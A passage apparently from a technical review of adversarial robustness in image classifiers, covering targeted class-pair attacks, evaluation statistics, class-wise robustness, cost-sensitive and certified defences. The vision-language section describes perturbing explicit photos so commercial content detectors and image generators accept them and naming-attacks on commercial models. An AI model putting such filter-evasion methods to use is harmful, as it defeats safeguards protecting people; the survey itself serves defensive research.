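For each pair, the evaluator runs a targeted attack on images of the origin class. The attack succeeds only if the target's logit is the highest of all, so a suitable quantity to push up is

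$$z_t-\max_{j\neq t} z_j,$$

which turns positive exactly when the model outputs the target $t$. The evaluator adds steps and restarts as for any other attack.

The results go into a matrix of target success rates. These are invented figures for four road signs:

| Origin | → Stop | → Yield | → Speed limit | → No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 4% | 62% | 2% |
| Yield | 3% | – | 5% | 1% |
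| Speed limit | 6% | 2% | – | 3% |
| No entry | 5% | 1% | 2% | – |

The attack's mean success rate over the 12 pairs is 8%, but an attacker who wants cars to drive through stop signs succeeds 62% of the time. A useful report gives the success rate for the worst pair, the mean, and the number of images tested for each pair.

An evaluator can also build a matrix from an untargeted attack by recording which wrong class the model assigns to each image. This takes much less computation, but it can badly understate the danger for a particular pair because each image is counted under only one wrong class. For example, if an attacker could make the model classify any cat as a dog or as a frog, an untargeted attack might turn every cat into a "dog" and leave the "frog" cell at zero.

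Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack paper summarised targeted attacks by their results for the easiest target class for each image, a random one, and the hardest. They called the easiest target the "best case", meaning best for the attacker. The tests of the denoising network used random targets, so they correspond to the second case.

### How many images, and how many pairs

Suppose an attack on one pair fails on all 300 images tried. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is 0.0099, so the true rate could still be about 1%. For zero successes in $n$ attempts, $3/n$ closely approximates this upper limit. A stronger attack may have a higher success rate.

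A claim about all 90 pairs at once needs more images, because any of the 90 could look better protected than it is by luck. Dividing the 5% by 90 allows for this. If the attack fails on all 300 images for every pair, the upper limit on its success rate becomes 2.5% instead of 1%. Getting the limit back to 1% takes 746 images per pair, which is feasible because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class.

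The worst cell tends to look worse than it is. If all 90 pairs had a true attack success rate of 5% and the evaluator used 100 images for each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 11%. The evaluator can correct for this by attacking the worst few pairs again on fresh images.

Measuring every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is impractical. With 50 validation images per class, it would take about 50 million attacks. At 4,000 gradients per image, the number used in the untargeted retest of the denoising network, that would be about 200 billion gradients. Even then, a pair with no successes in 50 attempts could have a true success rate of 5.8%.

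Testing random pairs gives a good estimate of the mean but is a poor way to find the worst pairs. If an evaluator tests 300 random pairs and finds no dangerous one, up to 1% of all pairs, or about 10,000, could still be dangerous. The evaluator should therefore start with the harmful pairs on the defender's list, then test pairs that are likely to be weak. Another option is to choose a few classes and test every pair among them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used all 56 ordered pairs of eight ImageNet classes, though its purpose was to generate images that two networks classify differently.

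### Which pairs are easy to attack

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues attacked all 90 pairs of handwritten digits on an undefended network. Their attack picks two pixels at a time and turns them fully on, so it changes a few pixels a lot instead of all of them slightly. It reached the target class in 97.05% of 90,000 attempts on test images, and the successful attempts changed 4.03% of the pixels on average.

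Even with a success rate that high, some pairs were harder to attack than others. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy and 1 and 7 were very hard. Some of this is probably because the attack could only add ink, which can turn a 1 into an 8 but not an 8 into a 1. A ranking of pairs from one kind of attack may therefore not hold for another.

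To compare pairs fairly, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of a pair as the average distortion needed across a range of success rates. They ran the attack with several limits on the number of changed pixels. Each limit $k$ gave a success rate $\tau_k$ and an average distortion $d_k$, and the hardness is the area under the curve through those points:

$$H(o,t)\approx\sum_k(\tau_{k+1}-\tau_k)\,\frac{d_{k+1}+d_k}{2}.$$

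If three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100% with distortions of 1%, 2% and 4% of the pixels, the hardness is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3%, or 1.8%. An evaluator can also calculate hardness with a per-pixel budget by running the attack at several values of ε.

Class pairs differed mostly in how much change it took to stop the network from predicting the original digit. After that, reaching the target took a similar amount of further change across pairs. Papernot and colleagues also proposed a way to predict hardness with little computation, by counting how many pixel pairs would help the attack if changed at its first step. The fewer there are, the harder the class pair should be to attack, and these predictions roughly matched the measured pattern.

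*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also reports large differences between target classes. It tested five on an undefended CIFAR-100 network, where attacks succeeded 95.3% of the time for "bicycle" but only 14.6% for "road". The paper suggests that some classes depend on colours or coarse features that small perturbations can't easily imitate.

The direction of an attack can matter as much as the choice of classes. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) used a substitute model to attack a detector of AI-generated images at 8/255. The attack made 45 of 117 generated images (38%) pass as real, but none of 122 real images pass as generated. By the calculation above, the true rate in the second direction could still be 2.4%. That is far below 38%, so averaging the two rates would hide a large difference.

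In adversarially trained networks, pairs of similar classes are usually weakly protected. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, recorded how networks classified attacked images from six datasets. The networks often confused cats and dogs with each other, as well as the digits 6 and 8, but almost never classified dogs as trucks. Similarity was a weaker guide in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which reports attacks on 12 models that process both images and text. On all 12, the origin and target images were more similar in successful attacks than in failed ones, but only slightly.

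### Weak classes behind a good average

Far more studies have measured robust accuracy class by class than pair by pair. This doesn't identify the target, but it does show which origins are exposed. Tian and colleagues found gaps between the best and worst class of 6 points on handwritten digits, 40 to 50 on several harder datasets, and up to 80 on ImageNet. Here are their PGD results for the standard adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10:

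| Class | Robust accuracy | Class | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% | Frog | 57.4% |
| Truck | 66.8% | Bird | 39.1% |
| Airplane | 63.8% | Dog | 38.6% |
| Ship | 63.1% | Deer | 36.7% |
| Horse | 59.5% | Cat | 25.3% |

The average is 52.1%, about twice the figure for cats. Other groups found a similar gap. In *WAT* (2023), a paper on improving results for the worst class, TRADES averaged 46% but scored 23% on its worst class.

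Adversarial training creates most of this inequality. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that PGD fooled an ordinary network on every image, so all classes were equally vulnerable. After adversarial training, the robust error was 34.3% for cars and 82.4% for cats. Cats also lost more clean accuracy, with a clean error of 32.8% against an average of 15.5%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) likewise found the largest differences between classes in adversarially trained networks.

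A weak attack understates the gap between classes because it overstates robustness most for the classes that most need testing. When Tian and colleagues used adversarial images transferred from another model, the gap on the network in the table shrank from 46.3 points to 19.4. They also strengthened PGD by rescaling the network's confidence before computing the loss. On MART, a different defence, this stronger attack lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 points on average, but by 10.2 points for deer and only 0.9 for automobiles.

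*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared classes in 22 published robust models without attacking them. It uses the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class to calculate a lower limit on the change needed to cause an error. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dog was the weakest in the other four.

They conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the gap between the best and worst class grows with the average score. Part of this growth is arithmetic, since a model with scores near zero can't have a large gap. One model had an average of 0.105 and a gap of 0.111, while a more robust one had an average of 0.465 and a gap of 0.333. Relative to its average, the weaker model treated classes less equally. Its worst class scored 0.047, compared with 0.283 for the more robust model, so the more robust model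 is still the better choice for a defender who cares about the worst class.

### Training for chosen pairs

If only some errors matter, a defender can train against those. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, start from a cost matrix $C$, where $C_{ot}$ is the harm done when an image of class $o$ passes as class $t$, and harmless errors get zero. Their training problem is

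$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_i L(f(x_i),y_i)+\alpha\sum_o\frac1{N_o}\sum_{i:\,y_i=o}\log\Big(1+\sum_t C_{ot}\,e^{-J_{i,t}}\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images, $N_o$ is the number of images of class $o$, and α weights the second term. $J_{i,t}$ is a lower bound on the margin of the correct class over $t$ that holds for every allowed change to image $i$. If $J_{i,t}$ is positive, no attack within the budget can make the network output $t$.

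With a cost of 1, a guaranteed margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and a margin of −2 adds 2.13. Raising the cost to 10 increases the penalty for a margin of −2 to 4.32. A pair with zero cost adds nothing, whatever its margin.

Zhang and Evans compared this with a network trained in the same certified way for all pairs. The figures are the share of origin images without a guarantee for that target, so no attack within the budget can do better:

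| Pair | Budget | Trained for all pairs | Trained for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 → 2 | 0.2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| Digit 6 → 5 | 0.2 | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| Digit 4 → 9 | 0.2 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Cat → airplane | 2/255 | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| Frog → bird | 2/255 | 19.90% | 1.20% |

Clean error also fell, from 31.80% to 27.88% for the frog-to-bird network, presumably because protecting all 90 pairs had reduced accuracy. The benefit shrinks as the list of pairs grows. For the ten most vulnerable digit pairs together, the share without a guarantee fell only from 11.14% to 7.02%.

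Zhang and Evans's results for single pairs report clean error and protection for the chosen pair, but not protection for the other 89 pairs. Those pairs have probably lost most of their protection, because the loss gives them no weight and a digit network without any robust training had no guarantees for any pair. The networks were also small, and the perturbation budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

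Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the harmful target has probability $p_t$, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) below

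$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_t)\right]$$

can make the smoothed classifier output the target. Here σ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The standard guarantee uses the runner-up class in place of the target. If σ = 0.5 and a network classifies 70% of an image's noisy copies correctly, gives a harmless wrong answer on 25% and gives the harmful one on 1%, the standard guarantee reaches 0.30, while the guarantee for the harmful target reaches 0.71. In this example, even without special training, the network is safer against the harmful error than the standard guarantee suggests.

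Training a model for a chosen pair of classes also improves protection. For one CIFAR-10 pair at a radius of 0.5, Xin and colleagues certified 92.4% of the origin images, compared with 58.0% for the best general method, at about the same overall accuracy. At a smaller radius, they certified almost the same share as Zhang and Evans's method (93.5% and 92.4%), but with an overall accuracy of 80.9% compared with 61.2%.

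They also tested photographs of skin lesions, counting a malignant lesion classified as benign as ten times as serious an error as the reverse. Without any attack, their method recognised 41.3% of malignant lesions, while the best of the other robust methods recognised 25.0%. That is a clear improvement, but the method still missed more than half of the malignant lesions, which is too many for doctors to rely on it.

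These methods all need guarantees, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't provide. *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari, 2019) instead changes the attack used in training. The attack looks for the image change with the highest expected cost, which steers images towards high-cost classes. The paper sets costs by how far apart two classes are in meaning, so mistaking a cat for a truck has a higher cost than mistaking it for a dog. An exponent controls how strongly the attack favours high-cost errors.

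Their results show that protecting chosen pairs can weaken protection for other pairs. With the strongest setting on CIFAR-10, errors under attack became less serious on average but more frequent, with robust error rising from 34.5% to 39.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust error rose from about 70% to 92.6%, and the network lost most of its protection between similar classes.

*Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (2021) also combines a cost matrix with adversarial training. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) trains on targeted adversarial examples too, but its aim is to reduce critical mistakes on ordinary images, such as photographs of medication.

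### Raising the weakest class

A defender without a list of harmful pairs may prefer to even out protection across classes. Most methods give weak classes more weight in training. CFA (Wei and colleagues, 2023) adapts the attack's strength to each class. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* that the weakest class on training images may not be the weakest on test images, so reweighting can favour the wrong class. They instead penalise the overall size (the spectral norm) of the matrix of errors under attack.

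Jin and colleagues trained the same network with each method and tested it with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. FAAL is another reweighting method. The last column follows from the other two:

| Method | Average | Worst class | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.38% | 12.90% | 51.2% |
| TRADES | 49.05% | 20.70% | 52.2% |
| CFA with TRADES | 50.10% | 26.50% | 52.7% |
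| WAT with TRADES | 46.16% | 30.70% | 47.9% |
| FAAL | 49.10% | 33.70% | 50.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 49.73% | 34.90% | 51.4% |

WAT raised robustness on the worst class by ten points compared with TRADES, but lowered it by an average of more than four points on the other nine. The method from Jin and colleagues raised worst-class robustness by 22 points compared with PGD training, with no visible loss for the rest, although individual classes may have lost some robustness. An attacker who starts from the worst class still succeeds about two times in three.

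On datasets with many classes, the worst-class score is mostly noise. A strong Tiny ImageNet network averaged 31.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but scored 0% on its worst class. Jin and colleagues raised the worst-class score to 4%, a gain of two images, since each class has 50 test images. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average of the worst 10% of classes on such datasets, which is steadier.

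None of these methods is a substitute for testing pairs of classes. A network's robust accuracy on cats could rise because it better resists attacks towards "frog" and "deer", while attacks can still make it classify cats as dogs as easily as before.

### Feature denoising is untested pair by pair

Nobody seems to have published a test of feature denoising on chosen pairs of classes. The class-by-class studies by Tian and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues include no network with denoising blocks, and the tests of the published denoising network used random targets or untargeted attacks. It is therefore unknown whether the blocks help against any particular origin-target attack, including the "banned" to "allowed" attack that Facebook AI had in mind.

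Such a test would need many images. In the random-target retest at 16/255, the attacker succeeded about 40% of the time, and the rates for the networks with and without blocks differed by two points. Detecting a difference that small on a single pair would take about 4,800 images of the origin class, if the two networks' errors are independent, and ImageNet's validation set has 50 per class. An evaluator could pool about 100 harmful pairs to test whether the blocks help on the group as a whole. Testing one pair would require more images of the origin class, which a company that removes banned pictures every day probably already has.

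## What adversarial training achieves today and where it stops

Tests on chosen pairs of classes are rare, so comparisons of current models must rely mostly on the standard untargeted scores. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16, an adversarially trained network with no added filter. It labels 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The 2018 model from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack.

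The newest entries in that ranking date from 2024, and at least one later network scores higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and relates them to one another by self-attention. It reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They report a 3.9-point improvement over a network that scored 71.07% under AutoAttack, but the lead over the WideResNet-94-16 is 1.3 points, about two standard errors on 10,000 test images.

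On ImageNet at 4/255, the MeanSparse version of Swin-L has the highest RobustBench score, 62.12%, measured with AutoAttack alone. The unmodified Swin-L scores 59.56%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack from a much larger experiment, which trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on about a billion images. That was 11.4 points above the previous record.

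### PGD and AutoAttack on the same images

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, lists scores for 21 robust ImageNet networks on one sample of 1,000 images at 4/255. These seven cover most of the range:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 196.8 | 79.0% | 64.4% | 61.4% |
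| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 198.1 | 78.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 28.6 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26.3 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2024) | 68.9 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |

Across all 21 networks, AutoAttack scores are 2.9 points lower than PGD scores on average, with gaps from 1.1 to 6.0 points. These gaps are small compared with the drops of tens of points in the LAFEAT tests, so ordinary adversarial training evidently leaves gradients that PGD can use. The two attacks rank the networks almost identically, but networks with close scores can change order. The MIMIR-trained Swin-L leads under PGD but not under AutoAttack, and the WideResNet-50-2 is 2.4 points ahead of XCiT-S12 under PGD but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack.

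With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The first Swin-L in the table scores 59.56% on RobustBench's larger test set, almost three points lower than here, so the order of the top three networks is uncertain.

### Where the gains came from

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from more training images. RobustBench has four entries that use the same network, a WideResNet-70-16, with different additions to the 50,000 training images:

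| Added training images | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic images from better diffusion models | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes changed somewhat between these entries, so the images may not account for all 13.6 points. Still, half as many synthetic images gave a better result in 2023 than in 2021, which suggests that their quality matters as well as the number. RobustBench doesn't count them as extra data, because the generators were trained on the same 50,000 photographs.

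Synthetic images also seem to prevent much of the robust overfitting described earlier. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping and tested the last saved weights, yet longer training kept helping. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, rose from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000.

Model size is the next largest factor. With 100 million synthetic images, a ResNet-18 scores 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scores 63.38% and the WideResNet-70-16 scores 66.10%. Wu and colleagues went from 71.31% to 74.97% by combining a larger model with longer training.

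The type of network has mattered less on CIFAR-10. ViT-B/2, which has a third as many parameters as the WideResNet-70-16, was only 0.6 points ahead of it after 2,000 epochs. Earlier attempts with transformers may have failed partly because of the optimiser. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, it reached 75.06% clean accuracy, compared with 94.35% with the Lion optimiser. Lion made almost no difference to a WideResNet.

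On ImageNet, newer designs have a clearer advantage. The ConvNeXt-T in the table has fewer parameters than the ResNet-101 and scores eight points higher under AutoAttack, though its training recipe also differed. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that even minor design changes matter, especially to the stem, the first part of the network. A standard vision transformer's stem processes each square of the image separately, while a convolutional stem uses several layers of small, overlapping filters.

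Training can matter even more than design. On the same 1,000-image test, three Swin-B networks of identical size from different research groups have AutoAttack scores of 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%. Two published networks are therefore a poor basis for comparing designs unless they were trained the same way.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the WideResNet-94-16, tried to predict how far this growth could go. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained many CIFAR-10 networks and fitted curves, called scaling laws, that relate robustness to network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. Researchers can also use these laws to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data.

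Earlier leading models had divided their computation badly. A model with a better balance beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. But the scaling curves imply that robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 will level off at about 90%, however much computation is used. Long before that limit, each further percentage point would require an impractical amount.

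To find out why, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. In some, the attack had changed what the picture appeared to show, so the original label was no longer right. They estimated that people, too, would score only about 90% on the attacked test set.

The best model fails on about 26% of attacked images. If about 10% of attacked images no longer show their original class, the remaining 16% are errors that a person would not make, so the model still has plenty of room to improve. A score of 100% would indicate a problem, however, because the model would have to give the original label to images that now show something else.

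Both estimates of 90% are rough, because one extrapolates far beyond any existing network and the other comes from a small study. The share of invalid images could also change with the model, because an attacker may have to alter the visible content more to fool a more robust network. The later result from Wu and colleagues is 1.3 points above the old record, which is consistent with slow gains but too small an increase to test the predicted ceiling.

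### What robustness costs

*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary ones. It uses several baselines, of which two are the most informative: an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and the best ordinary model on record. All figures are averages for $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models' clean accuracy | Gap to similar design | Gap to best ordinary model | Ten most robust: gap to best |
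|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | −7.6 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | −17.5 | −29.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model reflects differences in size, design and training data as well as the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Comparing it with an ordinary model of similar design is fairer, but about half of the baselines in that comparison are stand-ins. For example, the baseline for the WideResNet-70-16 is the accuracy of a smaller WideResNet-40-8. For many ImageNet networks, the comparison uses weights from the original training recipe, although better recipes now exist, which makes the loss look smaller than it is.

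On CIFAR-10, the apparent loss of clean accuracy depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. The best ordinary model reaches 99.50%, and the transformer from Wu and colleagues makes more than eight times as many errors on clean images. The loss looks almost negligible against RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, because the leading robust network is only 1.1 points lower and the transformer is higher. But the robust networks are larger and were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

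The other drawback is the amount of computation required. Wu and colleagues trained their large transformer for 10,000 epochs with ten attack steps per update. At their reported speed, and with 50,000 images per epoch, that takes about 43 hours on 256 TPU cores. The smaller transformer needed under three hours for 2,000 epochs. The large one was 3.7 points more robust but took about 16 times as long to train.

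Most of the computation in adversarial training no longer goes to long attacks. The Swin-L in the first table trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD, which took about 1,200 passes through the network per training image. The denoising network trained for 110 epochs with 30 steps, which took about 3,400 passes, though its perturbation budget was four times as large.

### Is the lost accuracy inevitable?

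*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that robustness is at odds with accuracy. In its example, each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Many weak features each equal $\eta y$ plus standard normal noise, where $\eta$ is small.

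With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature alone is barely better than chance, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on them. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn each $0.03y$ into $-0.03y$, which makes the average wrong 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

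They prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If the budget is at least 2η and the clean error is at most δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier with 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, so a classifier that trusts them over the strong feature is fooled whenever the two disagree. This limit applies to every classifier, so more data can't help.

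In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets, including CIFAR-10. Even the closest pairs were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so some function could label all those images correctly and keep the labels fixed throughout the budget. They attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to training methods that fail to find such a function. But a network may not be able to learn it from 50,000 examples.

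The synthetic-image experiments support their side, at least in part. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in training and tested ViT-B/2 with 40-step PGD:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points. The trade-off between them within TRADES also weakened. With 50 million synthetic images, raising β (the weight on robustness) from 2 to 6 still lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

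Much of the accuracy loss in early CIFAR-10 results came from a shortage of data, which better training can fix. The remaining gap could come from the same shortage or from a real conflict between robustness and accuracy. Such a conflict is more plausible on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the most robust models are still 13 to 21 points behind the best ordinary ones.

Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine two networks. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, and RobustBench lists it at 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Compared with the leading single network on the list, it gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy and loses 4 points of robust accuracy.

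### Changes outside the training budget

All these scores are for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Other norms allow different changes. The $\ell_1$ norm, for example, is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker with a budget of 12 can turn 12 colour values from fully off to fully on, which is far outside a per-pixel budget of 8/255. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to one value, or of about 2.3/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

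Scionis and colleagues attacked 30 defended networks under several norms, using 1,000 images per test. The table gives the lower of two scores, one under AutoAttack and the other under their own largest set of attacks. The attack budgets are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network | Trained against | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
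| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$ | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Jiang | $\ell_1$ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Maini | All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, Salman | $\ell_\infty$ | 3.0% | 1.6% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet, Singh | $\ell_\infty$ | 40.7% | 31.3% | 51.3% |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because both networks have the same design and come from the same research group. The network trained against per-pixel changes had almost no protection against sparse ones. The network trained against $\ell_2$ changes scored 13 points lower on the per-pixel test but 39 points higher on the sparse one. Training against all three norms did not produce the best all-round network here, though the networks also differ in other ways.

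The ImageNet rows are more encouraging, because the newer network keeps substantial protection against norms it never trained on, whereas the older one loses nearly all of its protection. Wang also reports raising the records for other norms, by 14.2 points for $\ell_2$ and 12.9 points for $\ell_1$. Better designs and more data therefore seem to extend protection to more norms as well as strengthen it. Broader protection isn't guaranteed, since two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist changes to a small number of pixels scored 0.0% on the per-pixel test.

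The ranking of two networks can also change with the per-pixel budget. One ImageNet network led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but fell behind at larger budgets.

These tests don't cover patches or spatial changes. A sticker covering 5% of an image may contain any colours, and a small rotation moves the whole picture without adding anything to it. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), the models' worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing. This is a severe standard because the 180 settings include the harshest attack at full strength, but a real attacker would choose that setting too.

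Robust networks can also label images differently from people even when the images haven't been perturbed in the usual sense. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made to target it, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time.

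Part of this is because the pictures were made to target those particular classifiers. But 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement. Adversarial training constrains the labels near real photographs but not in the rest of the space of possible images.

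### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Many use an image encoder such as CLIP, which converts images and captions into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. An attacker can change a picture so that its embedding resembles that of something else.

Adversarially training the encoder helps. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP to give attacked images nearly the same embeddings as the original encoder gives clean ones. When they put the new encoder into existing vision-language models without retraining the rest, it stopped attacks designed to make the models output a chosen text, at perturbation budgets of up to 4/255.

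Deployed systems appear to have little protection of this kind. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD against several public CLIP encoders, mostly at 8/255, and submitted the resulting images to commercial models whose weights they could not see. For one test they took photographs of ten celebrities and altered each to resemble each of the other nine. These are the results for the four models willing to name people:

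| Model | Named the chosen target | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

As with image classifiers, causing any error was much easier than causing a specific error chosen by the attacker. The second column also counts any errors the models would have made without an attack.

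In another test, close to the "banned" to "allowed" attack, Zhang and colleagues altered ten sexually explicit photographs to resemble dolls or teddy bears. Two commercial detectors that had flagged all the originals labelled the altered versions neutral. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of any of the originals but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered ones, depending on the generator and the target. The resulting cartoons kept the explicit content.

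Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, were harder to disguise, and some needed an attack budget of 32/255. The developers have since released newer models. But the attack method is about ten years old and needed no access to the systems under attack, so a determined attacker could probably do better. Even a hardened encoder would face twice the budget at which *Robust CLIP* stopped such attacks.

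### Guarantees and the choice of defence

A builder who can't accept the risk of a stronger attack can use a method with a guarantee, but the guaranteed scores are lower or cover smaller changes. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes one small network whose accuracy provably can't fall below 32.24% under any attack limited to changes of 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, only 0.4 percentage points above that minimum. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leading adversarially trained network has more than twice the robust accuracy, but no proven minimum.

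Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, works with much larger networks. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying each copy. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5. This denoising defence's guarantee holds however hard an attacker searches for a harmful change within that limit.

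The certified budget is small, though. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, moves each value by only about a third of 1/255. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 6.1, about twelve times as large.

More noise would extend the guarantee, but not far enough. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8 times the noise level (at 99.9% confidence). A radius of 6.1 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would obscure the picture. Classifying thousands of copies of every image is also too slow for many uses.

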